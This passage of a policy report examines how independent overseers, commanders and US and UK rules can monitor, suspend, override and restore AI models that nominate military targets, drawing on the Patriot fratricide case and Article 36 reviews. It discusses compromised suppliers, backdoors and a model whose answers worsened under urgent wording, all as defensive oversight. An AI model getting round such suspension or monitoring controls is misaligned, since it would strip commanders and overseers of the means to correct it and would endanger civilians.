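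According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the Air Force, which controlled the batteries, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific shot. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the 1970s, writes that this effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval. The batteries did not fire again in that campaign, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came.

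The partial restriction was too weak, and the later total ban was possibly too strong. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The total ban therefore exposed troops to danger. A narrower rule might have allowed automatic fire only at tracks that a second radar had confirmed. This may not have been feasible, because the board found that the links between air-defence systems were poor.

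Commanders imposed the restrictions in reaction to deaths, apparently without a threshold set in advance. A better trigger was available earlier, because the electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed badly in many exercises. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged, so even a rare identification failure was likely to put some aircraft at risk.

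The case also shows that the cumulative-sum test can miss serious errors in systems that act rarely. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. With the steps used above, two errors can raise the sum to at most 2.20, well below the threshold of 4. Systems that act rarely and whose errors kill people need a serious-incident trigger that works after a single incident.

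### Who may suspend a model, and what takes its place?

Different people can see different faults. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overseers who correct single outputs as they appear, developers who look for drift across many cases, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. In a targeting programme, any analyst should be able to stop a nomination. A unit commander should be able to suspend the model within the unit, and the programme manager and the independent overseer should each be able to suspend it everywhere. Software can suspend the model automatically on the simplest criteria, such as a wrong fingerprint. The supplier should report faults but have no means of switching the model off, which the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 also bars.

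Fewer people should have the power to restore a model than to suspend it. A mistaken suspension usually causes delay, but in an emergency it can lead to deaths, so there is an override for emergencies. If a unit commander could reverse the overseer's suspension at will, the overseer would only be giving advice.

Gaube and colleagues point out that people can intervene only if they understand when to act and have the means to do so. An analyst who has a stop button but no other way to do the work will be reluctant to press it. Each use therefore needs a written fallback procedure, such as returning to the previous version of the model, using a different sensor or doing the analysis by hand. If the supplier has been compromised, the previous version may not be an option. Tradewind AI's checklist calls for programmes to have procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that behaves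 in unintended ways, but it does not set thresholds for using them.

Overseers should measure the error rate of the fallback as well as that of the model. In the invented trial described earlier, 28 percent of approvals were wrong when analysts worked alone, compared with about 10 percent with the model and a two-minute review. If degradation raised the second figure to 15 percent, switching to unaided analysts at the same pace would nearly double the error rate, so suspending the model would protect civilians only if the force also slowed down.

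While a model is suspended, planners can often work more slowly. A warehouse will still be there tomorrow, for example, so they can wait for a second source. A force under missile attack cannot wait, so it needs a fallback that is ready immediately. A targeting cell of 20 people that uses software to match the output of an older cell of 2,000 should expect to handle far fewer targets by hand. Units can find out how many by working without the model for one day each month, which would also maintain their skills.

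### A commander's time-limited override

A commander may need to override a suspension briefly, as with a blocked input. If a model that locates artillery is suspended during a bombardment, soldiers may die before analysts find the guns by other means.

Nuclear regulation has a workable pattern. The eCFR lets a plant operator depart from the licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the rules is apparent. A licensed senior operator has to approve it beforehand. A military version could require a named senior officer to record:

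- the immediate danger to people, and why the fallback is inadequate
- the single function that the unit will use, and where
- the extra checks that analysts will make
- the time at which the override ends, at most six hours later

The software would send this record to the overseer and switch the function off again at the stated time. A second override for the same fault should require approval from an officer outside the unit. No commander should be able to override a suspension for a compromised supplier, because the enemy may be choosing what the model shows.

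The same regulation has a broader exception that lets operators depart from the licence in a national security emergency to meet objectives that the national command authority has designated. This would be a poor rule for targeting, because almost every strike in a war serves some national objective and the exception would cover nearly all use of the model. Danger to people within the next few hours is a narrower test, and an investigator can check afterwards whether it was met.

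The NRC can also grant relief itself. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* covers unusual cases in which enforcing a licence condition would cause an unnecessary shutdown with no matching safety benefit. The NRC then declines to enforce the condition for a set period. Under earlier NRC guidance, staff should still consider penalties for whatever caused the problem. An overseer could do the same when, for example, a late report trips a criterion but all the other evidence is good. The programme would get three more days but would still have to explain why the report was late.

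Commanders may come to treat overrides as routine. Before the strike on the school in Minab, senior officers reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence because doing so was expedient. The overseer should count overrides by unit and review any unit that uses more than a few in a month. Frequent overrides may mean that a commander is careless, the criterion is too strict or the fallback is too weak.

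### What evidence should a model need to return?

Returning a model to service should require an explanation of the fault, a correction and results from tests of the problem that triggered the suspension. If the problem was an untested update, restoring the approved file and checking its fingerprint may take minutes. After a loss of calibration, the programme needs new reliability diagrams from recent cases. If the model failed in snow, testers need new images of snow, because the developers will have used the old ones to make the repair. Testers should also rerun the ordinary tests, since a repair for snow can make the model worse in rain.

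To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent, testers need 59 new cases with no errors, or 93 with one error. They should choose the number of cases before testing, because if they keep adding cases until the result looks good, they will eventually approve a bad model by luck.

A staged return limits the damage if the repair has failed:

1. The model runs on live data, but analysts and commanders do not see its output. Testers compare it with what the analysts find. Diablo Canyon's licence has a similar rule, under which operators may return equipment to service under controls solely to test it.
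2. One unit uses the model for its least dangerous approved task, and investigators check every nomination they can.
3. Other units resume use after their analysts have trained on the new version. The running sum starts at 2 instead of zero, so two errors in a row suspend the model again.

Investigators sometimes never find the cause of a failure. The Defense Science Board noted that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the Patriot incidents had happened. A model with an unexplained fault may still return to use, but only for tasks where new tests give direct evidence that it works. The task in which it failed should stay suspended.

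Knowing why a model failed may not be enough to justify returning it to service. In the example of the hurried officers, the programme could tell users to avoid words such as "quickly" and resume using the model. Kwik considers this option but prefers to retire the model pending extensive tests, because a model that responds to urgency may also respond to anger or desperation. This caution is justified when the model is used to choose targets, since officers in combat cannot be expected to write calmly. The same model might still be used to extract place names if tests show that emotional wording does not change the names it finds.

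Some suspended models should not return to service. Tradewind AI recommends writing retirement conditions into the plan, so that a system leaves service automatically when it meets them. These conditions could include three suspensions for the same fault within a year, or the loss of the last supplier able to repair the model. The force should keep the retired model file and its logs, because investigators may have to re-examine strikes from years before if they learn more about the fault.

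## How much of this do United States rules require?

The Pentagon has binding rules for testing, securing and buying software, and a directive on autonomous weapons. None of them clearly requires a programme to document the use limits of a model that nominates targets, to measure the model's calibration, or to set in advance the error rate at which it will suspend the model. A 2024 framework came closest, but the White House rescinded it in June 2026.

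How firm a rule is depends on who can set it aside. Only Congress can change a statute. A presidential memorandum binds the departments until a president withdraws it. The defence secretary's office issues directives and can waive them. Department instructions and manuals bind programme offices but often allow tailoring, while a programme manager can ignore a guidebook.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon published Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must verify the software and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must operate within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. After the software changes,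 testers must check that the safety features still work. Operators must have training and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research chief joins them for the first review and the acquisition chief for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

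A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find, track and rank candidates first. The directive therefore covers some target-ranking software, provided it is part of a weapon. If one unit builds Fieldglass, the invented vehicle-recognition aid, into a missile launcher to point out vehicles to the crew, the directive's testing rules apply. The directive does not apply if another unit runs the same model on analysts' screens and passes the coordinates to aircraft carrying ordinary bombs, although this unit may use the model for far more strikes.

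Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Clearer definitions would help with weapons, but software that only makes recommendations would still fall outside the directive unless the Pentagon also widened its scope.

### The rescinded framework of 2024

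President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) in October 2024. It aimed to put AI to use in national security while protecting human rights, privacy and safety. Most of its detailed rules were in a companion framework, which applied to the military and the intelligence agencies.

One of those rules barred agencies from using AI to estimate collateral damage or casualties before a strike, or to check for noncombatants, unless they tested the system rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life. Trained staff responsible for such estimates also had to oversee it. In the hypothetical case described earlier, where software estimated civilian harm for each strike option, the programme would have needed test results for those estimates.

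The framework required agencies to assess the purpose, risks and data quality of high-impact uses, test the system in a realistic setting, train operators not to over-rely on it, and monitor it afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements by giving written reasons. The framework set no error rates, and agencies largely supervised themselves. But a programme that followed it would have produced much of the evidence an overseer needs, including a definition of the approved use.

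### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 set a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and it listed test and evaluation among the possible sources of delay.

The board cannot waive an act of Congress, but on paper it could waive much of Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's testing instructions for a particular programme, because these are the department's own rules. An overseer should therefore ask for every waiver the board has granted to a targeting programme, with the reason and the end date.

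A 30-day goal allows testing but limits which tests are practical. The earlier plan to test for missed launchers in 20 conditions needed 11,940 trials, or about 400 a day for 30 days. If the supplier releases the model in July, testers also can't film launchers in snow within that time. A programme could meet the goal by giving the new model to office staff within 30 days and keeping the older, tested version for targeting until the trials are complete.

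### What NSPM-11 demands

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that the systems they adopt "are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". They must also test these systems rigorously.

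Some of the memorandum's definitions are close to what an overseer would want. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", so nobody can test reliability until those conditions are written down. Robustness includes performance outside the intended conditions. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. However, the memorandum does not require separate error rates for different targets or places, calibrated confidence scores, or a level of performance that would trigger corrective action.

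Its testing clause lists confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. All except reliability mainly concern whether the system is secure, running and able to exchange data. A model could do well on those four and still label grain trailers as rocket launchers, so protection against wrong nominations depends largely on how testers interpret "reliability".

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and recovering from a drop in performance, but no provision in the public text uses the term. A classified annex might use it, or the drafters may have removed a clause but kept the definition.

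The rule on suppliers is more specific. Agencies must ensure "that no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability to prevent use of" an AI system on which US personnel depend. Nor may any such party be able to disable or degrade the system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule followed the dispute with Anthropic described earlier, but it is useful regardless, because an unannounced update can invalidate every test result.

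The memorandum lets agencies enforce this rule "through contractual clauses or other means", but a contract can only forbid a supplier from switching a model off. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers could still do so, which is another reason for the armed force to hold its own copy. The force also needs a fast way to approve repairs. A supplier that finds a backdoor, even at night or on a weekend, should be able to reach an official with the authority to suspend the model or accept a corrected version within hours.

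Another clause directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Since those policies include reliability, a company that kept supplying unreliable models could in principle lose its contracts. But the clause sets no error rate and does not require agencies to take a failing model out of service. It was probably aimed at restrictions that suppliers impose. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for operational needs, and must report each one to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

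EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum, NSPM-11, pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Its criticism that the memorandum removes guardrails is fair on targeting, because the rule on casualty estimates ended with the old framework and the public text of NSPM-11 contains nothing similar.

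The memorandum gave the budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a replacement policy for AI in national security systems. The policy should follow the civilian rules in budget-office memorandum M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, keep monitoring it, and stop any use that does not comply with the minimum practices. If the new policy copied that last requirement, a general duty to stop would apply to targeting models for the first time, though still without a numerical threshold.

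### Did the Pentagon meet the deadlines?

NSPM-11 also gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, a deadline that passed on 3 September. No revised directive appears to be public, though the Pentagon may have signed one without releasing it. The update must respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's policies, but the memorandum does not require it to cover decision-support software.

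The department issued other AI guidance at about that time. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It covers how the department develops software with the help of AI, not how well a model recognises targets.

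Standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) were due on 3 October. The defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had to submit them to two White House officials for review. The memorandum allows classified versions and calls for publication only "where appropriate", so the two officials could have received the methods on time even though there is no public sign of them so far.

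The choice of the National Security Agency suggests that the methods will concentrate on security. The memorandum mentions "high-security AI systems", and the agency's expertise is in codes, intelligence and protecting networks. It is well placed to check whether someone has altered a model file, but testing whether a model confuses combine harvesters with tanks requires different experts.

### The 2026 defence act

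The closest thing to a statutory requirement for model assessment is section 1533 of the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. It required the Pentagon to set up a team for AI model assessment and oversight by 1 June 2026. The team has until 1 June 2027 to produce a standard framework covering matters such as performance, testing, security and ethical use, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

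The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this duty. But the framework is due 15 months after the start of the Iran campaign, and the assessments are due seven months after that. The Pentagon's AI office leads the team and is also in charge of Maven, so the act does not provide an independent assessment of Maven.

Other sections cover smaller parts of the problem:

- Section 1061 makes the Pentagon report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to the congressional defence committees, with a description of the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Target-nominating software that is outside the directive needs no waiver, so these reports will not mention it.
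- Section 1507 prevents the defence secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. It preserves people who could attack a targeting system, without requiring anyone to send them to do it.
- Section 1504 creates a working group to help the department's data systems exchange information. Poor links of this kind mattered in the Minab case.

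The Institute for Law & AI notes that the act also bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The ban may reduce the risk of a compromised supplier, but it provides no evidence about the models that are still allowed.

### The House proposal for 2027

During work on the 2027 act, members of the House proposed bringing AI decision support for targeting and planning under Directive 3000.09. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* links the proposal to the use of AI to plan strikes in Iran. Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, told the magazine that "you now need to have some kind of governance around those too."

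The proposal addresses the right gap, but the directive was written for weapons, and some of its rules would suit decision-support models badly. Realistic testing, retesting after changes and operator training would be useful for Maven. The rule on human judgment would add little, since a person already approves each nomination. Senior review of every change would be unworkable. In the earlier example of 40 approved uses and a new model every month, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to conduct 480 reviews a year, or almost two every working day. A better rule would require senior review only for new uses that could lead directly to a strike and leave routine updates to testers.

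### The Senate framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee took a broader approach to autonomous weapons and military AI. Its text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text would put the existing review of autonomous weapons into law and ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

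Several of its requirements match what an overseer would demand. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and include ways to intervene or stop them. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If it included mistaken target nominations that analysts had caught, the Pentagon could pool evidence from many units before a strike went wrong.

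The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions and against enemies that adapt, although the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A program like Maven might not be covered. Requirements for fail-safes and manual control suit a machine that acts by itself, but for software that proposes targets, the drafters would need to define a safe failure, such as an empty list of proposed targets with a warning that the software has stopped searching.

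A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, is pending and uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. A rule based only on that definition would again leave out decision support.

An amendment filed in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would bar the Pentagon from spending money on any advanced AI system that the defence secretary had found to pose an unacceptable risk to human control. This resembles a suspension criterion, because a formal finding would end the system's use. But the secretary, who would make the finding, also commands the system's users. The criterion also covers only risk to human control, and a model can nominate the wrong targets while remaining entirely under human control.

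### Where the 2027 bill stands

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The Senate committee reported its bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber released a version that day. The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

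The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover procurement and research. Their headings include a repository for test and evaluation, a revised testing route for some programmes, and a pilot of automated data-security tools for AI systems. None of the headings mentions decision support or Directive 3000.09. This is only weak evidence that the House proposal lacks such rules, because Congress often puts them in other titles. In the 2026 act, for example, the waiver reports were in the tenth title and the model assessments in the fifteenth. It is too early to count either the House proposal or the Senate framework as part of the final act.

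### A test with an invented targeting programme

A programme manager has to combine many separate instructions, and their joint effect is hard to judge by reading each one alone. Lugo and Davis examined how the rules would apply together to an invented programme called Targeting AI. Its software combines optical images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The software runs on computers in the field, where connections are poor.

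They followed the programme through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. At each of five points, they asked what the rules required the programme office to write, decide or check. They rated the support "explicit" if the rules gave a direct requirement, role, trigger or content, "partial" if the rules were relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was no meaningful guidance. For comparison, they took an ordinary flight-planning program through the same process.

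| Concern | Rating | What the rules provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | A required test strategy, plus advice on AI performance across operating conditions | Most AI-specific content is outside the core instructions |
| Data | Partial | Protection of data and planning for the government's rights to use it | Required records of data origin, label quality and dataset versions |
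| Security and traceability | Partial | Cybersecurity and supply-chain checks throughout the system's life | A record linking each release to its data, model file and settings |
| Management after fielding | Partial | Plans for support, monitoring and updates | Thresholds for detecting drift, retraining and renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Principles on accountability, intended use and human control | A required document or review that checks them |

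The existing rules were generally good enough for the flight planner, whose data have known owners and whose calculations can be repeated. This comparison suggests that the gaps come from applying software rules to AI rather than from weak software rules in general.

Lugo and Davis warn that a programme office might treat a major change to a model as a routine software update and skip the necessary tests. They also warn that, after a targeting failure, investigators might be unable to tell whether the cause was poisoned data, a compromised model, a flaw in the code or an untrusted component.

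One author, who has experience of defence acquisition, did all the coding, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed. The published definitions and sample worksheet would help someone to repeat the exercise. Until someone does, the difference between "partial" and "explicit" is best read as one informed person's judgment. The study also covers only planning documents, and a real programme could do more than they require or ignore them.

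Two of the ratings are probably too high for a targeting system. Testing is rated "explicit" only because the study counts advisory guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. The core instructions require a test strategy but are less specific about random variation in a model's output or changes in its surroundings. If only binding rules counted, "partial" would be more accurate.

The rating for management after fielding depends heavily on the budget office's memorandum M-25-22, which covers monitoring, independent evaluation, rollback and standards for new versions. The memorandum excludes AI bought for national security systems, which include systems critical to military missions. A targeting programme could adopt the same terms, but the memorandum would not require it to.

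The study used the documents in force in November 2025, before the January strategy and NSPM-11. It also omitted Directive 3000.09 and the framework under NSM-25. Adding the directive would probably change little for software that only recommends targets. The framework might have raised the rating for human oversight at the time, but it no longer applies.

Lugo and Davis propose modest reforms that would create an AI branch of the software pathway, add an annex on training and test data to the data strategy, and require each programme to define what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed approval. The Pentagon could make these changes without Congress. But unless they were written into law, a later secretary could undo them, and the Barrier Removal Board could waive them for an individual programme.

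### Are the testing guidebooks binding?

The department's 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems contains much of the technical advice an overseer needs, including the warnings about metrics and synthetic data described earlier. But it is guidance for developmental testing, which is done while a system is being built, and programmes can depart from it without a waiver. They can also depart from Tradewind AI's responsible-AI checklist without one.

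Operational testing, in which typical users try a system in realistic conditions, has a firmer legal basis. Federal law requires major weapons programmes to complete it before full production. But under the Pentagon's own instruction, programmes on the software pathway do not count as major programmes, whatever they cost, so the requirement does not automatically apply to them. Programmes that the operational test director oversees must follow a 2024 manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems. An independent overseer should therefore find out early whether a targeting programme is on the director's oversight list.

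The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are broader than the testing rules. They call for explicit, well-defined uses, testing within those uses throughout a system's life, traceable methods and data, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These aims are sound, and a programme could cite them to support nearly everything an overseer might ask for, but they do not specify which documents are required, who must approve them, or what happens if one is missing.

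### The demands compared with current rules

The table shows how much of each demand United States rules required for decision-support software in early December 2026, excluding proposals that were not yet law. "Binding in part" means that the rules require a programme to do something relevant to the demand, but not to meet all of it.

| Demand | Status | What exists | What no binding rule requires |
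|---|---|---|---|
| Written use limits | Guidance | Ethical principles, responsible-AI checklist | A list of approved tasks, places, conditions and users |
| Traceable training and test data | Binding in part | Instructions on protecting data and securing rights to it | Records of origin, label quality and dataset versions |
| A log of each nomination | Guidance | The principle of traceability | Saved inputs, model version and analyst's action |
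| Errors by target, population and environment | Binding in part | A required test strategy, with advice on varied conditions | Error limits for each group |
| True confidence scores | Nothing specific | General advice on probabilistic performance | A calibration test on nominated targets |
| Trials of analysts with the model | Guidance | Advice on human factors and oversight | A measured effect of human review on errors |
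| Adversarial testing | Binding in part | Cybersecurity testing, legal protection for some red teams | Tests with camouflage, decoys and planted reports |
| Control over supplier changes | Binding | NSPM-11's rule on disabling and modifying systems | A deadline for approving urgent repairs |
| Suspension and return | Guidance | Rollback advice, and a general duty of controllability in NSPM-11 | Thresholds for suspension and evidence for return |
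| An independent overseer | Nothing specific | An assessment team led by the Pentagon's AI office | Review by an outside body with its own access to evidence |

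## What do the laws of war and other militaries require?

The laws of war apply to every attack, including one that began with a software recommendation, and no Pentagon board can waive them. Two duties in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, are most directly relevant to decision support.

### Articles 36 and 57

Article 36 applies before a force starts to use a weapon. A state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Many lawyers read this as a duty to assess normal expected use, not every possible misuse. States do not have to publish their reviews or let an outsider carry them out.

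Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on each attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Throughout an operation, the force must also take "constant care" to spare civilians.

The treaty does not specify how certain a commander must be. In the earlier launcher example, a model's nominations were right 67 percent of the time in one district and 17 percent in another. No article forbids starting from either figure, but a commander who does not know which one applies cannot judge how much more checking a nomination needs. Separate error rates for each environment therefore help anyone trying to comply with Article 57, even though the article does not mention them.

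The duty to verify targets also limits how far a commander can use lack of time as an excuse. A unit under missile fire may have only seconds, but planners who chose a fixed building weeks before a campaign had time to look at a recent photograph. Unnamed sources told CNN that senior officers bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. If they did, that would be hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

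More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom, China and Russia. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, so the treaty itself bound neither side in the 2026 war. Israel, India and Türkiye are also outside it. States generally accept the core of Article 57 as customary law, which binds everyone. Customary law is less settled on weapons reviews. According to Kwik, there is growing agreement on a basic duty to make sure a force can use its weapons lawfully, but many lawyers consider this duty narrower than the one in Article 36. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

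### Is decision-support software a means or method of warfare?

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only makes recommendations. Those who think it doesn't rely on the ordinary meaning of the article's words. They argue that a program that displays a list of targets doesn't injure anyone, and that armed forces have never sent maps, binoculars or radios for legal review merely because they help someone aim. If the article covered everything that informs an attack, they argue, lawyers would also have to review weather forecasts.

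Those who favour review reply that the drafters wrote "means or method" as well as "weapon", so they must have intended the extra words to add something. They argue that the way a force selects its targets is a large part of how it fights. A lawyer who reviewed only the bomb would find it lawful without examining the software that selected its target. Kwik assumes that reviews should extend to decision support, citing work by the legal scholar Klonowska, but does not try to settle the dispute.

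The second view seems stronger for software that names or ranks targets, because such software, unlike a weather forecast, is meant to influence who gets hit. The word "method" also fits, because the danger often comes from combining a model with a procedure. If the Israeli officers quoted by +972 Magazine were right, their unit combined a rating system with reviews of about 20 seconds. A lawyer could have judged whether that combination was lawful, but the rating system alone was neither lawful nor unlawful.

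Article 57 applies whichever side is right, because it binds the people who plan the attack, however lawyers classify their tools. But it applies late, when a commander already has the nomination and perhaps little time.

### Why a single review fits a changing model poorly

Because so few states carry out reviews, Kwik suspects that most reviews of military AI happen once, just before adoption. Many states with a review process interpret the requirement more broadly and conduct a review at each main decision from early study to adoption. These reviews also end when the software enters service, although developers may keep retraining a model for years afterward.

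Some national rules require another review after a change. Australia reviews modifications of existing weapons, and the United Kingdom reviews a system again when its use or capability changes. This works for a distinct change, such as a new warhead on a missile, but a model can change through many updates that each seem too small to need legal review. Suppose a model has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and each monthly update raises it by 0.2 percentage points. After a year the rate is 3.4 percent, and the model nominates more than three times as many civilian vehicles as before. Reviewers can catch this if they compare each version with the last one that lawyers approved, and not just with the previous month's.

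Sometimes people learn something new about a model that hasn't changed, as with the language model that gave hurried officers worse answers. Kwik calls this an "epistemic transformation". Belgium's procedure covers such cases by requiring the armed forces to resubmit a weapon if relevant new information becomes available after the review. New information is a better trigger for another review than a modification is, provided that somebody is collecting the information.

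### Repeated review and assessment in deployment

Kwik, writing for the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, proposes two linked processes. In the first, iterative review, every legal approval is provisional. Reviewers keep working after the model is adopted, gathering data from its use without waiting for complaints. They can restrict or withdraw the approval as soon as the evidence changes. If traditional clothing caused a drone's errors, as in the earlier example, reviewers might ban flights over regions where people commonly wear it. Commercial software developers and drug regulators already work in a similar way.

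Those drones kept killing civilians for a month, and a legal office may need longer than that to respond. The units therefore carry out the second process, assessment in deployment, themselves. They track how their attacks affected civilians and share reports with neighbouring units and headquarters. A commander has to act on these reports even if the unit's own drones have never failed. Software that records its inputs and outputs could do some of this work.

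Kwik offers this as best practice and accepts that the law does not yet require it. A continuing duty is hard to find in Article 36, because its wording covers nothing after adoption. The duty of "constant care" supports one better, at least on a generous reading, because it applies throughout the operation. The US military's Law of War Manual lists assessments and investigations after an attack among the feasible precautions.

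One serious objection is that a drone checking the results of yesterday's strike cannot look for today's threats. The other is that provisional approval means fielding a model that may turn out to be unlawful to use, and learning this from the harm it does. Kwik replies that nobody can test every situation in advance, so a reviewer can only be reasonably convinced on the evidence available. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason to start with the least dangerous uses.

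Kwik's framework assumes good faith. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and a commander who did not know about a risk will usually lack the intent needed for a criminal conviction. Once commanders receive reports of a system's mistakes, its continued use becomes much harder to defend. A force therefore has a legal incentive not to look for mistakes. An overseer with its own access to strike records could report mistakes to commanders anyway and record the date they received each report.

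### The United Kingdom's JSP 936

British policy is more detailed than the treaty and firmer than current American rules about withdrawing systems. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, binds the ministry's staff wherever it uses the word "must". It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance imagery and tools that develop courses of action, so it would apply to a British system like Maven.

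Who must approve a use depends on its risk rating, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Uses rated critical or severe go to the ministry's second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Those rated major go to a central body, such as the committee that approves investments. The ministry's main organisations, such as the Army, can themselves approve uses rated moderate or minor.

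The rating assumes that all safeguards work as intended, which could make a targeting model look safer than it is. A programme might count the analyst's check as a safeguard and reach a rating of "moderate", even though a 20-second check caught few of the model's mistakes in the invented trial described earlier. The policy gives special attention to AI used in attacks, but the rating still determines whether such a project goes to the top of the ministry. Approvers should ask for the rating both with and without the human check.

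| Subject | What staff must do | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Define the conditions in which the AI has performed acceptably, test across them and at their edges, and show that it behaves safely outside them | Report how much of the range the tests covered |
| Data | Record where data came from, and keep separate sets for training, testing and verification | Collect the verification data separately, where possible |
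| Errors | Set performance targets for the operating context, and analyse data and models for harmful bias | Justify the measures of performance used to tune the model |
| Uncertainty | No specific duty | Provide measures of uncertainty that users can understand |
| Operators | Involve users in testing, including tests of updates | Identify other sources of information for a person who receives the AI's advice |
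| Use and updates | Monitor performance and surroundings, and retest old and new behaviour after an update | Have an expert check output that supports risky decisions |

The duties on operating limits and data are close to what an independent overseer would require. The performance targets are weaker, because each programme chooses its own. Where AI replaces or assists people, the policy suggests that it may be enough to show performance "globally at least equivalent" to the existing method. In the same invented trial, analysts working alone made 57 errors, missing 30 launchers and wrongly approving 27 other vehicles. With the model and a 20-second review, they made 51 errors, missing 11 launchers and wrongly approving 40 other vehicles. The new method could therefore meet the overall standard while wrongly approving nearly 50% more vehicles. For targeting, a programme should show equivalence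 separately for each kind of error.

The ministry requires staff to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The same applies to development or deployment when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent. The policy therefore imposes a duty to suspend, but it does not specify an error rate, who decides, or what evidence is needed to return a system to use. A programme could meet the first part of the rule by adopting a numerical test like the running sum described earlier.

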